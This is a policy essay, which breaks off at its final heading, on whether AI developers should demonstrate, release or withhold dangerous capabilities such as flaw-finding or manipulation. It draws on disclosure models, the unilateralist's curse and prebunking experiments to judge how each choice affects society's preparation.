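# Public demonstration versus withholding as ways to prepare society for dangerous AI capabilities

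## What it means to demonstrate or withhold an AI capability

AI developers test new models before release, partly to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find exploitable flaws in widely used software, help a novice make a pathogen, or write effective propaganda. When a test reveals such a capability, the developer has to decide what to tell people about it and whom to let use it. Some researchers and companies argue that society prepares only for dangers it has seen, so they favour showing or releasing the capability early. Others would withhold it so that defenders can get ready first. Both camps believe their choice leaves society better prepared, so evidence could in principle settle the disagreement.

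Developers were facing this choice by late 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing their most capable future models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Less than a week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed developers' willingness to hold a model back among the factors that decide whether people lose control of it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated checks that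 catch harmful use. Johnson also treats a six-week delay as a delay to release, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, makes clear that it applied to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. A delay to training postpones a capability rather than withholding one that already exists.

The release pause gave Anthropic time to fix its own filters. Such a pause also helps a hospital or a bank only if someone has told them what to prepare for, and that decision is separate from the decision to pause.

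### The options, from silence to open weights

A developer has at least seven courses open to it, in rough order of openness:

| Option | What the public learns | Who can use the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | The developer's own staff |
| Private report to government | Nothing at first | The developer's staff, and perhaps officials |
| Public warning without details | That a danger exists | As above |
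| Demonstration | What the model can do, with some evidence | As above |
| Vetted access | Usually that the capability exists | Chosen outsiders as well |
| Hosted service with safeguards | Whatever users discover and share | Anyone who signs up, within limits the developer can tighten |
| Open weights | Whatever anyone can find by studying the model | Anyone with the hardware, for good |

A demonstration shows that a capability exists, through a test, a report or a display, without giving anyone else the means to use it. Release lets the public use the capability, through a hosted service, where the model runs on the developer's computers, or as open weights, where anyone can download the model's parameters and run it. Withholding keeps the capability, or the method behind a finding, from the public. Withholding is silent if the developer tells nobody and warned if the developer announces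 the danger. With vetted access, the developer gives a withheld capability to chosen users, usually defenders, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability.

A developer can take one course first and another later. When researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, the companies told the US government first and the public later, and kept their methods secret, as Anthropic (2026) explained in December. Sometimes a developer plans the sequence as a staged release, making a system available in steps and studying the effects between them. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gives the example of the language model GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019.

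The last step in the table is the biggest because the developer cannot undo it. The operator of a hosted service can watch for misuse, tighten its filters and cut users off. Claude Fable 5, for instance, a model of the same class as Mythos, was released to the public in June 2026 with what thezvi, in *AI #172*, called "strong safeguards". Solaiman notes that once people have downloaded a model, they can disable its content filters, and the developer can hardly track what they do with it. The developer also doesn't always get to choose when a model becomes downloadable. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

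A developer decides both what the public knows about a capability and who may use it, and the table gives each choice its own column. As a developer moves from silence to demonstration, the public learns steadily more while the set of users barely changes. A developer can also release a model without telling anyone what it can do, sometimes because the developer does not know. Writers on biological risk have reached a similar view. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue against placing openness and secrecy on a single scale, and Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, writes that disclosure "need not be binary", since it matters how and to whom the finder reports a problem. For AI research, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the effect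 of disclosure depends on what knowledge a researcher shares, with whom, and when. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that people who are permitted to use a system also need the resources and skill to run it.

Both demonstrating and withholding a capability can backfire. Lewis and colleagues recount that US concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme, so a public warning can interest attackers even when it contains no technical instructions. They also describe a 2013 case in which researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, but withheld its genetic sequence from publication to keep it from anyone who might make the toxin. This severely restricted the number of groups who could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories did receive strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original finding about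 the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had slowed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it first appeared.

### What counts as adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, or how widely the capability has spread. By this definition, society has adapted if harm falls while just as many people have the capability. Withholding can also reduce harm, by limiting how many people can get hold of the capability, but society may not have adapted at all.

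Bernardi and colleagues trace harm along a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, a first harm results, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and release decisions act on development and spread. Adaptation acts on the remaining links by avoiding the harmful use, defending against the first harm, or remedying the damage. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an email written to fool one particular person. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay for a general audience by one of the same authors, gives an everyday example of each kind of adaptation. Laws that the police visibly enforce deter some criminals (avoid), a spam filter stops the email from reaching its target (defend), and insurance pays back some of the money if the target is fooled (remedy).

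The essay offers road traffic as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing, after seat belts, airbags, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. Smoking is a less encouraging case. Bernardi and colleagues point out that decades passed between wide understanding of the harm and measures to reduce it. Society can also adapt before the danger arrives. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattack in anticipation of the spread of AI tools that find software flaws.

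### Two claims about preparation

The case for early exposure is that it makes people and institutions adapt, while the case for holding back is that somebody uses the time gained. Both claims could be true, or both false, so evidence against one is not evidence for the other. For example, schools might ignore a new capability until their pupils have it, while software companies make good use of three months' notice.

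The most convincing evidence that exposure prepares society would be that people or institutions who had encountered a capability coped with it better later than similar ones who had not. New rules or checks that appear soon after a release are weaker evidence, because the release may only have sped up changes already under way. It would count against the claim if people learned of a danger and changed nothing, as happened for a long time with smoking. It would also count against the claim if they changed in an unhelpful way. For example, someone might come to doubt all video without gaining discernment, the ability to tell true content from false. If a demonstration prompted as much adaptation as full public use, the claim about exposure would survive, but the argument for release would be much weaker, because a demonstration gives attackers no tool.

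The claim about delay has two parts, and both must hold. The first is that withholding produces extra time. How much depends on the proliferation lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability from other sources. A leak can shorten the lag, and so can rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the flaw or method that its first finder kept private. For a rough sense of scale, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

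Defenders then have to use those months for work they would not otherwise have done, and finish it before the months run out. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the lag an "adaptation buffer" for this reason, and suggests filling it with work such as training the operators of critical infrastructure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly describes the current stage of open-weight AI as a narrow window in which societies can still prepare deliberately. Repaired software, replaced systems or filled stockpiles, dated within the lag, would be evidence that defenders used the time. A long lag with few such changes would count against the claim. Silent withholding looks especially weak by this test, because hardly anyone outside the developer knows that there is something to prepare for.

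The effects of demonstrating or withholding a capability are hard to test because researchers cannot observe what would have happened under the other choice. Nobody can rerun 2019 with the full GPT-2 public from the first day, so if little harm followed the staged release, the staging may have worked or the danger may have been slight anyway. Comparing different capabilities helps little, since developers presumably withhold the ones that worry them most. Researchers also cannot count attacks that never happened or see silent withholding, so they can study only the cases that someone chose, or was forced, to disclose. They may also be tempted to count any change that follows a release as adaptation. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sensibly proposes defining the outcome of interest and the causal chain that leads to the shock before designing a measurement of resilience.

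### Why the kind of danger matters

There may be no single answer, because publicity helps defenders only if they can act on what they learn. Software is the favourable case because, as Shevlane and Dafoe observe, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and automatic updates can then carry it to users. Security researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a deadline after which the details become public. The deadline puts pressure on the maker and accounts for the possibility that someone else already knows about the flaw. Attackers are already exploiting some flaws, known as zero-days, when the details become public, so secrecy was no longer protecting anyone from them.

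Biological weaknesses are often harder to fix than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, and publishing a method for making such a virus would do little to help defenders. Millett doubts that countdowns to publication suit biological weaknesses, because some may have no fix, or none within the 45 days after which the US cybersecurity agency may publish a software flaw. But companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences with software, which its makers can patch. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports that two of four such tools, after being updated to catch AI-redesigned proteins, robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. The useful distinction is therefore between weaknesses that people can fix quickly and those they can't, and a biological danger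 can involve both.

Manipulation differs again because knowing about it is part of the defence. A person who knows that software can imitate a voice has some protection against a fake call from their boss. Inoculation, or prebunking, applies this idea by exposing people to a weakened and explained example of manipulation so that they resist later attempts. But Shevlane and Dafoe are sceptical of the advice simply to "warn society". Recognising people by their voices is useful and deeply ingrained, and nobody can patch it like software. Warnings may also make people distrust true information. Bernardi and colleagues point out that public figures can then dismiss real incriminating evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Publicity about manipulation could therefore both protect people and cause harm, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

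### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers both claims. Formal models work out when release or delay should help, given assumptions about attackers and defenders that still need checking. Randomised experiments on warnings and deepfakes include a comparison group, but they study individuals rather than institutions. Data on software flaws show what software makers did before and after publicity, in the field where repair is easiest. The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is close to a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers create the comparison, because some organisations had the model and others did not. Release histories show how long withheld capabilities stayed out of general reach, which helps establish whether delay gains any time, but not whether anyone used that time. Records from schools, publishers, banks and legislatures show how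 fast institutions responded after public releases, usually without a comparison group. Case reports of warnings and demonstrations are the weakest evidence statistically, but they come closest to isolating what happens when the public learns of a danger without gaining the means to cause it.

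## Models of when release helps and when delay helps

### Buying time while the price falls

Training the best AI model costs more every year, while matching an earlier model's abilities costs less. Toner bases the case for delay on this difference. A government that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI has what Toner calls a frontier target. It needs to watch only the largest and most expensive systems, which few organisations can build. Stopping novices from hacking a power grid is a fixed-capability target. The skill needed for the attack stays the same unless the grid's defences improve, but a model with that skill gets cheaper. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

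Toner was answering a stricter proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes that states keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists, much as they already do with nuclear and chemical weapons. States would track high-end AI chips and stop smugglers from diverting them, developers would guard model weights against theft, and companies would build safeguards that detect and block malicious use. Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind this plan, agreeing that terrorist groups exist, that advanced AI could make mass attacks much easier, that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks today, and that one success might kill thousands or millions of people.

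For Toner, the difficulty is that any given AI capability keeps getting cheaper to build. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons, up to a point, because a bomb takes a lot of enriched uranium. If the amount needed kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. A permanent ban on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their plan is difficult. They class enforcing export controls and countering insider threats as "wicked problems", which are open-ended and which no technical fix will settle. But even perfect enforcement of today's controls would not stop AI capabilities from getting cheaper.

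This objection is convincing against a permanent ban but much weaker against a delay of a year or two. Toner supports the existing lag between private frontier models and their open equivalents, and reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a temporary delay. The remaining dispute is mostly about what defenders should do in the meantime. Toner's suggestions, offered as a non-expert's sketch, include using the best models to build defensive tools and getting those tools into widely used software before attackers have equally good models, planning for recovery from large cyberattacks, and stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics.

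Restricting access can lengthen the adaptation buffer by delaying the date when everyone has the capability, and good forecasting can lengthen it by showing defenders earlier what is coming. Forecasting is an attractive way to gain months because nobody has to withhold anything. Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

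Some people Toner has talked to are more optimistic. They argue that defenders with the newest model can stop attacks that use anything older, so only the frontier matters. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases. But a hospital has to buy the defensive software, install it and train its staff, however good the model is.

Toner notes that the buffer can also fail if several new threats arrive at once, if infrastructure operators can't change their practices in time, or if new techniques suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The last of these would end the buffer immediately. Toner's argument also doesn't specify how long the buffer lasts, which can only be determined from release histories.

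### What a warning gives away

Delay helps only while a capability is scarce, and talking about it can make it less scarce. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) uses the term for a risk that arises from spreading true information. A genetic sequence for a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because someone could use it directly. An idea hazard can arise without such detail. For example, demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone will set out to build another. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public. An attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm, and defenders narrow that search when they announce which ones they fear most.

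In AI, publishing a model's weights is a data hazard, demonstrating a capability is an idea hazard, and a public warning alone is mainly an attention hazard. Even a warning could shorten the proliferation lag, because rival developers could learn from it what to aim for.

Withholding also carries risks. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable. He also suggests that it may be infeasible to keep military technology secret once it is more than about one generation ahead of the enemy's. If AI is similar, models will leak faster when a developer withholds several generations of them, which will limit how much delay withholding can achieve. His suggestion is speculative, and the paper catalogues hazards without estimating how common or serious they are. Bostrom adds that in many cases the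 best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a reason to expect too much release even when everyone means well. Suppose that N developers have the same dangerous capability, and that releasing it would have a true value to society of V\*, which is negative. Nobody knows V\*. Each developer forms an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error, and releases if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, one developer wrongly releases with probability

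p = 1 − F(−V\*)

and the probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V\*)^N.

If V\* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single developer mistakenly releases about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases is about 50% with four developers and about 58% with five. The group is biased towards release even though no individual developer is, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

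A careful developer can correct for this without consulting anybody. It should estimate the value of release on the assumption that every other developer has considered it and decided against it. In one example with four developers, where the true values are normally distributed around zero, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 1, rather than 0. But the correction depends on knowing roughly how many others have the capability, and silent withholding hides that number. Consulting the others may not help either, since revealing the capability may be the step in dispute.

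*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions how far people should defer to one another. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that a rule of conformity might not have had a net benefit historically, since dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. Its example is Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing against the opinion of his colleagues. The reply makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says people already understand the harms and well-meaning individuals play only a small part. AI development fits the model imperfectly because companies earn money from releases. Their estimates therefore probably err towards release, and the true problem may be worse than the formula implies.

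The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any one party can block an action, the party most pessimistic about it decides. If every developer and agency involved had to approve a public warning, society would get too few warnings.

### Learning by exposure

OpenAI argues for exposure through what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and learns from each one before releasing the next. In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition gives the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks firsthand, and put rules in place. He added that OpenAI would change its plans if the harms of deployment, such as help to malicious actors, came to outweigh its benefits.

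The argument for iterative deployment combines two kinds of learning, one by developers and one by institutions. A developer that releases a model sees how people misuse it and can improve its safeguards, even if no school or bank changes anything. This is a good reason to release a hosted service, where the developer can act on what it learns, but a poor reason to release open weights. Iterative deployment has an obvious weakness as a way to teach institutions, because people see what the current model can do, while the danger they should prepare for usually comes from the next one.

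In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic and others had expected for several years that AI would change most areas of policy, but that policymakers who looked at the products of the time saw something closer to the latest consumer app. He says the evidence became "undeniable" only in the months around Claude Mythos Preview. The public could not use that model, so his account suggests that a striking demonstration can persuade people whom years of public releases had not. However, Amodei was describing his own company's model while promoting legislation, and policymakers who had never used a chatbot might have found the demonstration harder to believe.

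A stronger argument for exposure is that withholding leads to a larger shock later. If capabilities improve faster inside a company but it releases them no more often, outsiders face bigger jumps. Whether bigger jumps are worse depends on how harm grows with their size. If harm grows with the square of the size, for example, two jumps of size 1, with time to recover in between, cause 2 units of harm, while one jump of size 2 causes 4. If harm grew only in proportion to size, the total would be the same either way. The first assumption seems more plausible for institutions that can handle one new problem at a time but not several at once. However, public demonstrations could prevent much of the surprise, because they let outsiders follow the capability without being exposed to its use.

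### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that restriction should be the main defence. They argue instead for resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm and keep its essential functions. They recommend protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and investing in direct defences such as early warning systems. They expect these measures to help whatever happens with AI. They also favour spreading AI widely, including through open model releases, but concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. So most of their programme would work just as well if a developer withheld its models, provided people knew what to prepare for.

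They argue that nonproliferation fails all at once, because a society that relied on it has no other defense if a model's weights leak or an adversary learns to train its own model. Restriction can also create new weaknesses, because when many products depend on the same few permitted models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows.

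In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. If restriction delays access by no more than that, they argue, preparation should come first. They also warn that a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo a defence based on nonproliferation, and that without resilience "the damage will be that much greater when the dam eventually breaks."

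They support this with a precedent for open release. Fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it large numbers of unexpected inputs, have for years found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became a core tool of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The two also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, because many of them lack the capacity that large software companies have.

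The 2026 essay is more open to delay than the earlier one. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting automated flaw-finding would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed. A year later, they accepted that AI might upset that balance, that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. Their position is now close to that of Toner, who also wants a short delay and extensive preparation.

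Both positions depend on institutions preparing. Resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government's response so far has been "underwhelming". An institution may fail to prepare because it doesn't believe in the danger or because it lacks the money, staff or authority. Arguments for exposure usually assume the first explanation, in which case exposure could convince it. If the second is true, the institution will be just as unprepared after a release as before, and it will also be under attack.

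### The objection to secrecy

Preparing for a capability is hardest when outsiders don't know it exists. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability 3 to 9 months after it first appears. He expects them to wait longer with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously, and no outside expert could check the reasoning.

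Secrecy may also fail against the people it is meant to stop. Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He used to think openness would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. This partly answers Bostrom's worry about demonstrations. It is less convincing for rival American companies, which presumably can't spy on each other as well as a foreign state can, and so may learn more from an announcement.

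Kokotajlo would have a developer tell the public what its latest systems can do, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, and publish its safety case, the argument that it is not endangering people. He does not want everything released, and would keep the weights out of terrorists' reach. He accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks the extra scrutiny is worth it.

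His main fears are that developers will lose control of AI or that a small group will use it to seize power, so his objection is little evidence about whether publicity would reduce cyberattacks or bioterrorism. But it is a strong argument against silent withholding, whatever the danger. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who later became a White House adviser, as saying that deliberative regulation "is simply impossible" when the public and even many experts are uninformed.

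### Who gains more from publication

Much of the disagreement so far comes from picturing different attackers and defenders. To compare them, Shevlane and Dafoe ask what publishing a piece of research adds to what each side would have known anyway. An attacker gains little if he would soon have discovered the same thing himself, or if he lacks the skill to use it. He gains most if he could never have found it but can easily apply it.

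The same considerations apply to defenders, but they also need three other things. Somebody must have the resources to look for a solution, an adequate solution must exist, and it must reach the people who need it at a cost they will accept. If any of these is missing, publication helps defenders very little, even if they fully understand the danger. Attackers need less, since one person who reads a paper and acts on it may be enough.

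Publishing software flaws tends to pass this test. Skilled criminals are already searching for the flaws, so some attackers often know what is published or would soon find it, while publication gives defenders the chance to write a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed concepts and conclusions from the debate over software disclosure, and warned against assuming that the balance of benefit and harm would be the same for AI. Someone who wants to produce fake audio may be unable to invent the method, so publishing it helps them a lot, while defenders have nothing to patch.

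Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020, mainly about research papers, and their framework gives more varied answers when applied to the models of 2026. The norms of software security fit an AI system that finds software flaws better than one that generates fake audio. But releasing a flaw-finding system, unlike disclosing a single flaw, can reveal thousands at once to anyone who runs it, and the people who write patches may not keep up.

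The framework also helps assess the common argument that withholding a capability is pointless because others will soon have it. Whether that is true depends on who the others are. A rival company a few months behind will rediscover most capabilities, but a terrorist group cannot train a frontier model and has to wait until somebody releases one. Withholding can protect against that group for as long as the rivals also withhold, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too.

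### Setting a deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choice between release and delay for a single software flaw. A planner acting in the public interest sets a protected period during which the flaw stays secret, and the software's vendor decides when to release a patch. Because a faster patch costs the vendor more and customers bear part of the losses from attacks, the vendor, left alone, takes longer than is good for society. The planner cannot write the patch but can threaten to publish the flaw. Publication would bring more attacks and make each further day of delay more expensive for the vendor.

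In a simplified version with invented numbers, the vendor pays 3,600/t to produce a patch in t days. Attackers cause losses of 1 a day while the flaw is secret and 9 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

- With no deadline, the vendor minimises 3,600/t + t/4 and releases the patch on day 120. The total cost to society, counting the patch and all the losses, is 30 + 120 = 150.
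- With immediate publication, the vendor minimises 3,600/t + 9t/4 and releases the patch on day 40. The total cost is 90 + 360 = 450.
- With a 60-day deadline, the vendor releases the patch on day 60. The total cost is 60 + 60 = 120.

The vendor meets the deadline because waiting another day would save it about 1 in development costs but add 2.25 to its share of the losses. Sixty days is also best for society in this example, because it minimises 3,600/t + t. Immediate publication produces the fastest patch but by far the worst result. Complete secrecy does better, but users still wait twice as long as they should for a patch.

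Arora and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that the planner should set a shorter period than the vendor would like and that the patch and the disclosure will sometimes coincide. They also find that more time does not always produce a better patch.

The case for disclosure is weaker in another model, from *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, where releasing an update itself discloses the flaw and users install the update only if the protection seems worth the trouble. Disclosure can then be the best policy only if hackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, the update mostly helps them attack people who haven't installed it. AI tools that find flaws reduce this effort, so on this model they should strengthen the case for disclosure, at least where users install updates promptly.

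It is harder to set a useful deadline for a general AI capability. A deadline works on someone who can fix the problem and will suffer if they don't. If a developer announced that it would release a powerful hacking model in six months, a bank might respond because it would bear its own losses. No one has the same ability and incentive to defend against mass persuasion. The developer also controls only its own release date, and competitors may build the same capability at a time it can't predict or delay.

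### A worked example

A small example, again with invented numbers, combines the arguments about time. Suppose defenders need A months to prepare once they have a capability, and A_w months if they have only a warning about it. Others obtain the capability after B months if its developer withholds it. A month of exposure is one in which attackers have the capability and defenders are not yet ready.

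If the developer releases the capability at once, attackers and defenders start at the same time and society is exposed for A months. If it withholds the capability silently, defenders do nothing until others obtain it and then need the same A months, so the exposure is just as long but begins later. If it withholds the capability but issues a warning, defenders start immediately and have B months before attackers catch up. This leaves A_w − B months of exposure, or none if defenders finish before then.

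With A = 12 and B = 7, the results are as follows.

| Developer's choice | Months of exposure | If A_w = 18 | If A_w = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | A | 12 | 12 |
| Silent withholding | A, starting B months later | 12 | 12 |
| Warned withholding | max(0, A_w − B) | 11 | 17 |

Warned withholding is better than immediate release when max(0, A_w − B) is less than A. Since A is positive, this is the same as requiring A_w − B < A, or

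B > A_w − A.

Delay helps only if it is longer than the extra time defenders need when they have a warning instead of the capability itself. A 7-month delay is just enough if that extra time is 6 months, but too short if it is 12. We therefore can't judge whether a delay is long enough without knowing how well people can prepare from a warning. A software company warned about a class of flaw may lose hardly any time, while a school warned that pupils will soon have a machine that writes essays may struggle to plan until teachers have tried one.

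The rule is fragile, however, because the model keeps defenders on the slower schedule even after the capability has become widely available, when in reality they would obtain it in month 7 along with everyone else. If A_w is 24, they would have done 7/24 of the work by then, and finishing at the faster pace would take another 12 × 17/24 = 8.5 months instead of 17. On this assumption, warned withholding beats immediate release for any positive B. If the early work proved useless, they would start again and face 12 months of exposure, the same as under silent withholding. So unless a warning leads defenders into a slow plan that they then refuse to abandon, the case for immediate release cannot rest on preparation time alone and needs some factor that the model leaves out.

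One such factor is that a warning can shorten the delay, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. In the original example, if the announcement helped rivals obtain the capability in 5 months rather than 7, withholding it with a warning would leave 13 months of exposure and so be worse than immediate release.

The model also omits vetted access, which would have the opposite effect. Defenders who receive the capability while others wait can work at the faster pace from the start, so their exposure is max(0, A − B), or 5 months. Defenders without access still have only a warning. A hosted service could in principle limit everyone's exposure to the same 5 months if its safeguards stopped every attacker while letting defenders learn from it. Real safeguards let some attackers through, and each one reduces the benefit.

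In the model, every month of exposure is equally harmful. Twelve months of exposure starting today might do less damage than twelve starting in month 7 if attackers have better tools to combine with the capability by then, or if several withheld capabilities arrive together. That would favour early release, and is another form of the stored-shock argument. But later exposure could instead be less harmful, for example if another cautious company obtains the capability before the general public does.

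The table also leaves out the benefits that people forgo during a delay. A seven-month delay in releasing a model that finds software flaws also keeps programmers from using it to fix them, and the same model may be useful for medicine or teaching. A developer might reasonably accept a few more months of exposure in exchange for large benefits, though probably not if the harm could be a pandemic.

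Finally, defences sometimes improve for reasons unrelated to AI, such as when companies replace old computers or hospitals upgrade their software. If such changes cut A from 12 months to 10 while a developer kept quiet, silent withholding would leave 10 months of exposure and would be better than immediate release, even though nobody had deliberately used the delay.

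## Experiments on warning people about manipulation and deepfakes

The worked example depended on how well people can prepare when they have a warning but not the capability itself. Psychologists have measured something close to this for manipulation. In dozens of experiments, they have warned some people but not others, then compared how the two groups judged misleading posts or fake videos. They usually choose at random whom to warn, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the warning caused it. But most of the experiments measure only what people recognise or believe a few minutes later.

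### How inoculation works

Many of these warnings follow inoculation theory, which dates from the 1960s and borrows its central idea from vaccination. An inoculation starts with a forewarning that someone will try to mislead you, which should make you want to resist. It also includes an example of the manipulation, weak enough to do no harm, and an explanation of what is wrong with it.

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos that follow this pattern, of about 90 seconds each. Each covers one trick: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. The narrator warns viewers that they may meet the trick online, explains how it works, and then shows silly examples, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy* for incoherence.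 The examples are fictitious and avoid politics so that viewers don't feel their own side is being attacked.

These videos teach people to recognize a manipulation technique, whereas older inoculations prepared them for one false claim. In principle, the lesson also applies to new claims. That would be useful against AI-written propaganda, since nobody can list its claims in advance.

### The favourable trials

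Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the videos in six randomised studies with 6,464 participants. Each person watched either an inoculation video or a neutral one of similar length, then rated ten invented social media posts, about half of which used the trick. The researchers report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the group averages measured in standard deviations. With a *d* of 0.5, the average treated participant scores higher than about 69% of the control group, and with a *d* of 0.2, about 58%.

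In the first five studies, the videos improved recognition of the trick, the skill they taught directly, by between 0.28 and 0.68. The effects on the judgements this skill was supposed to improve were smaller. They ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 for telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones and from 0.10 to 0.22 for the quality of what people said they would share, and some were too small to distinguish from chance. A sixth study retested the emotional-language video a year later and found somewhat larger effects on all three measures.

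The effect was smaller outside the laboratory. Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, and about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, a random 30% of them saw a headline and a question about which manipulation technique, if any, it contained. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from these viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the advertisement. The viewers did better by at most 4.5 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 on a scale for comparing proportions. The researchers had set 0.10 beforehand as the smallest effect worth having.

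A more recent trial, reported in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. In February 2025, the researchers showed about 375,600 Instagram users in the UK aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement that warned them about emotional manipulation and gave a fake headline as an example, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". In a poll up to ten days later, 59.6% of the treated group correctly identified the fearmongering in another invented headline, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap of about 21 points had not shrunk.

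I would not put much weight on the size of that gap.

The advertisement reached 375,600 users, but the comparison rests on 806 poll answers. Users counted as treated only if they watched at least half the video, which about 12% did, while the control group passed no such filter. People who watch that much of an advertisement about manipulation may already be better at spotting it. Instagram also allowed only one question with two possible answers, and the control group did worse than chance, which suggests that the wrong answer was oddly attractive. The effect did not fade, which is also suspicious because a lasting difference between the people in the two groups would produce the same pattern. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that more motivated users may have been more likely to answer the follow-up poll.

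### Whether recognition changes behaviour

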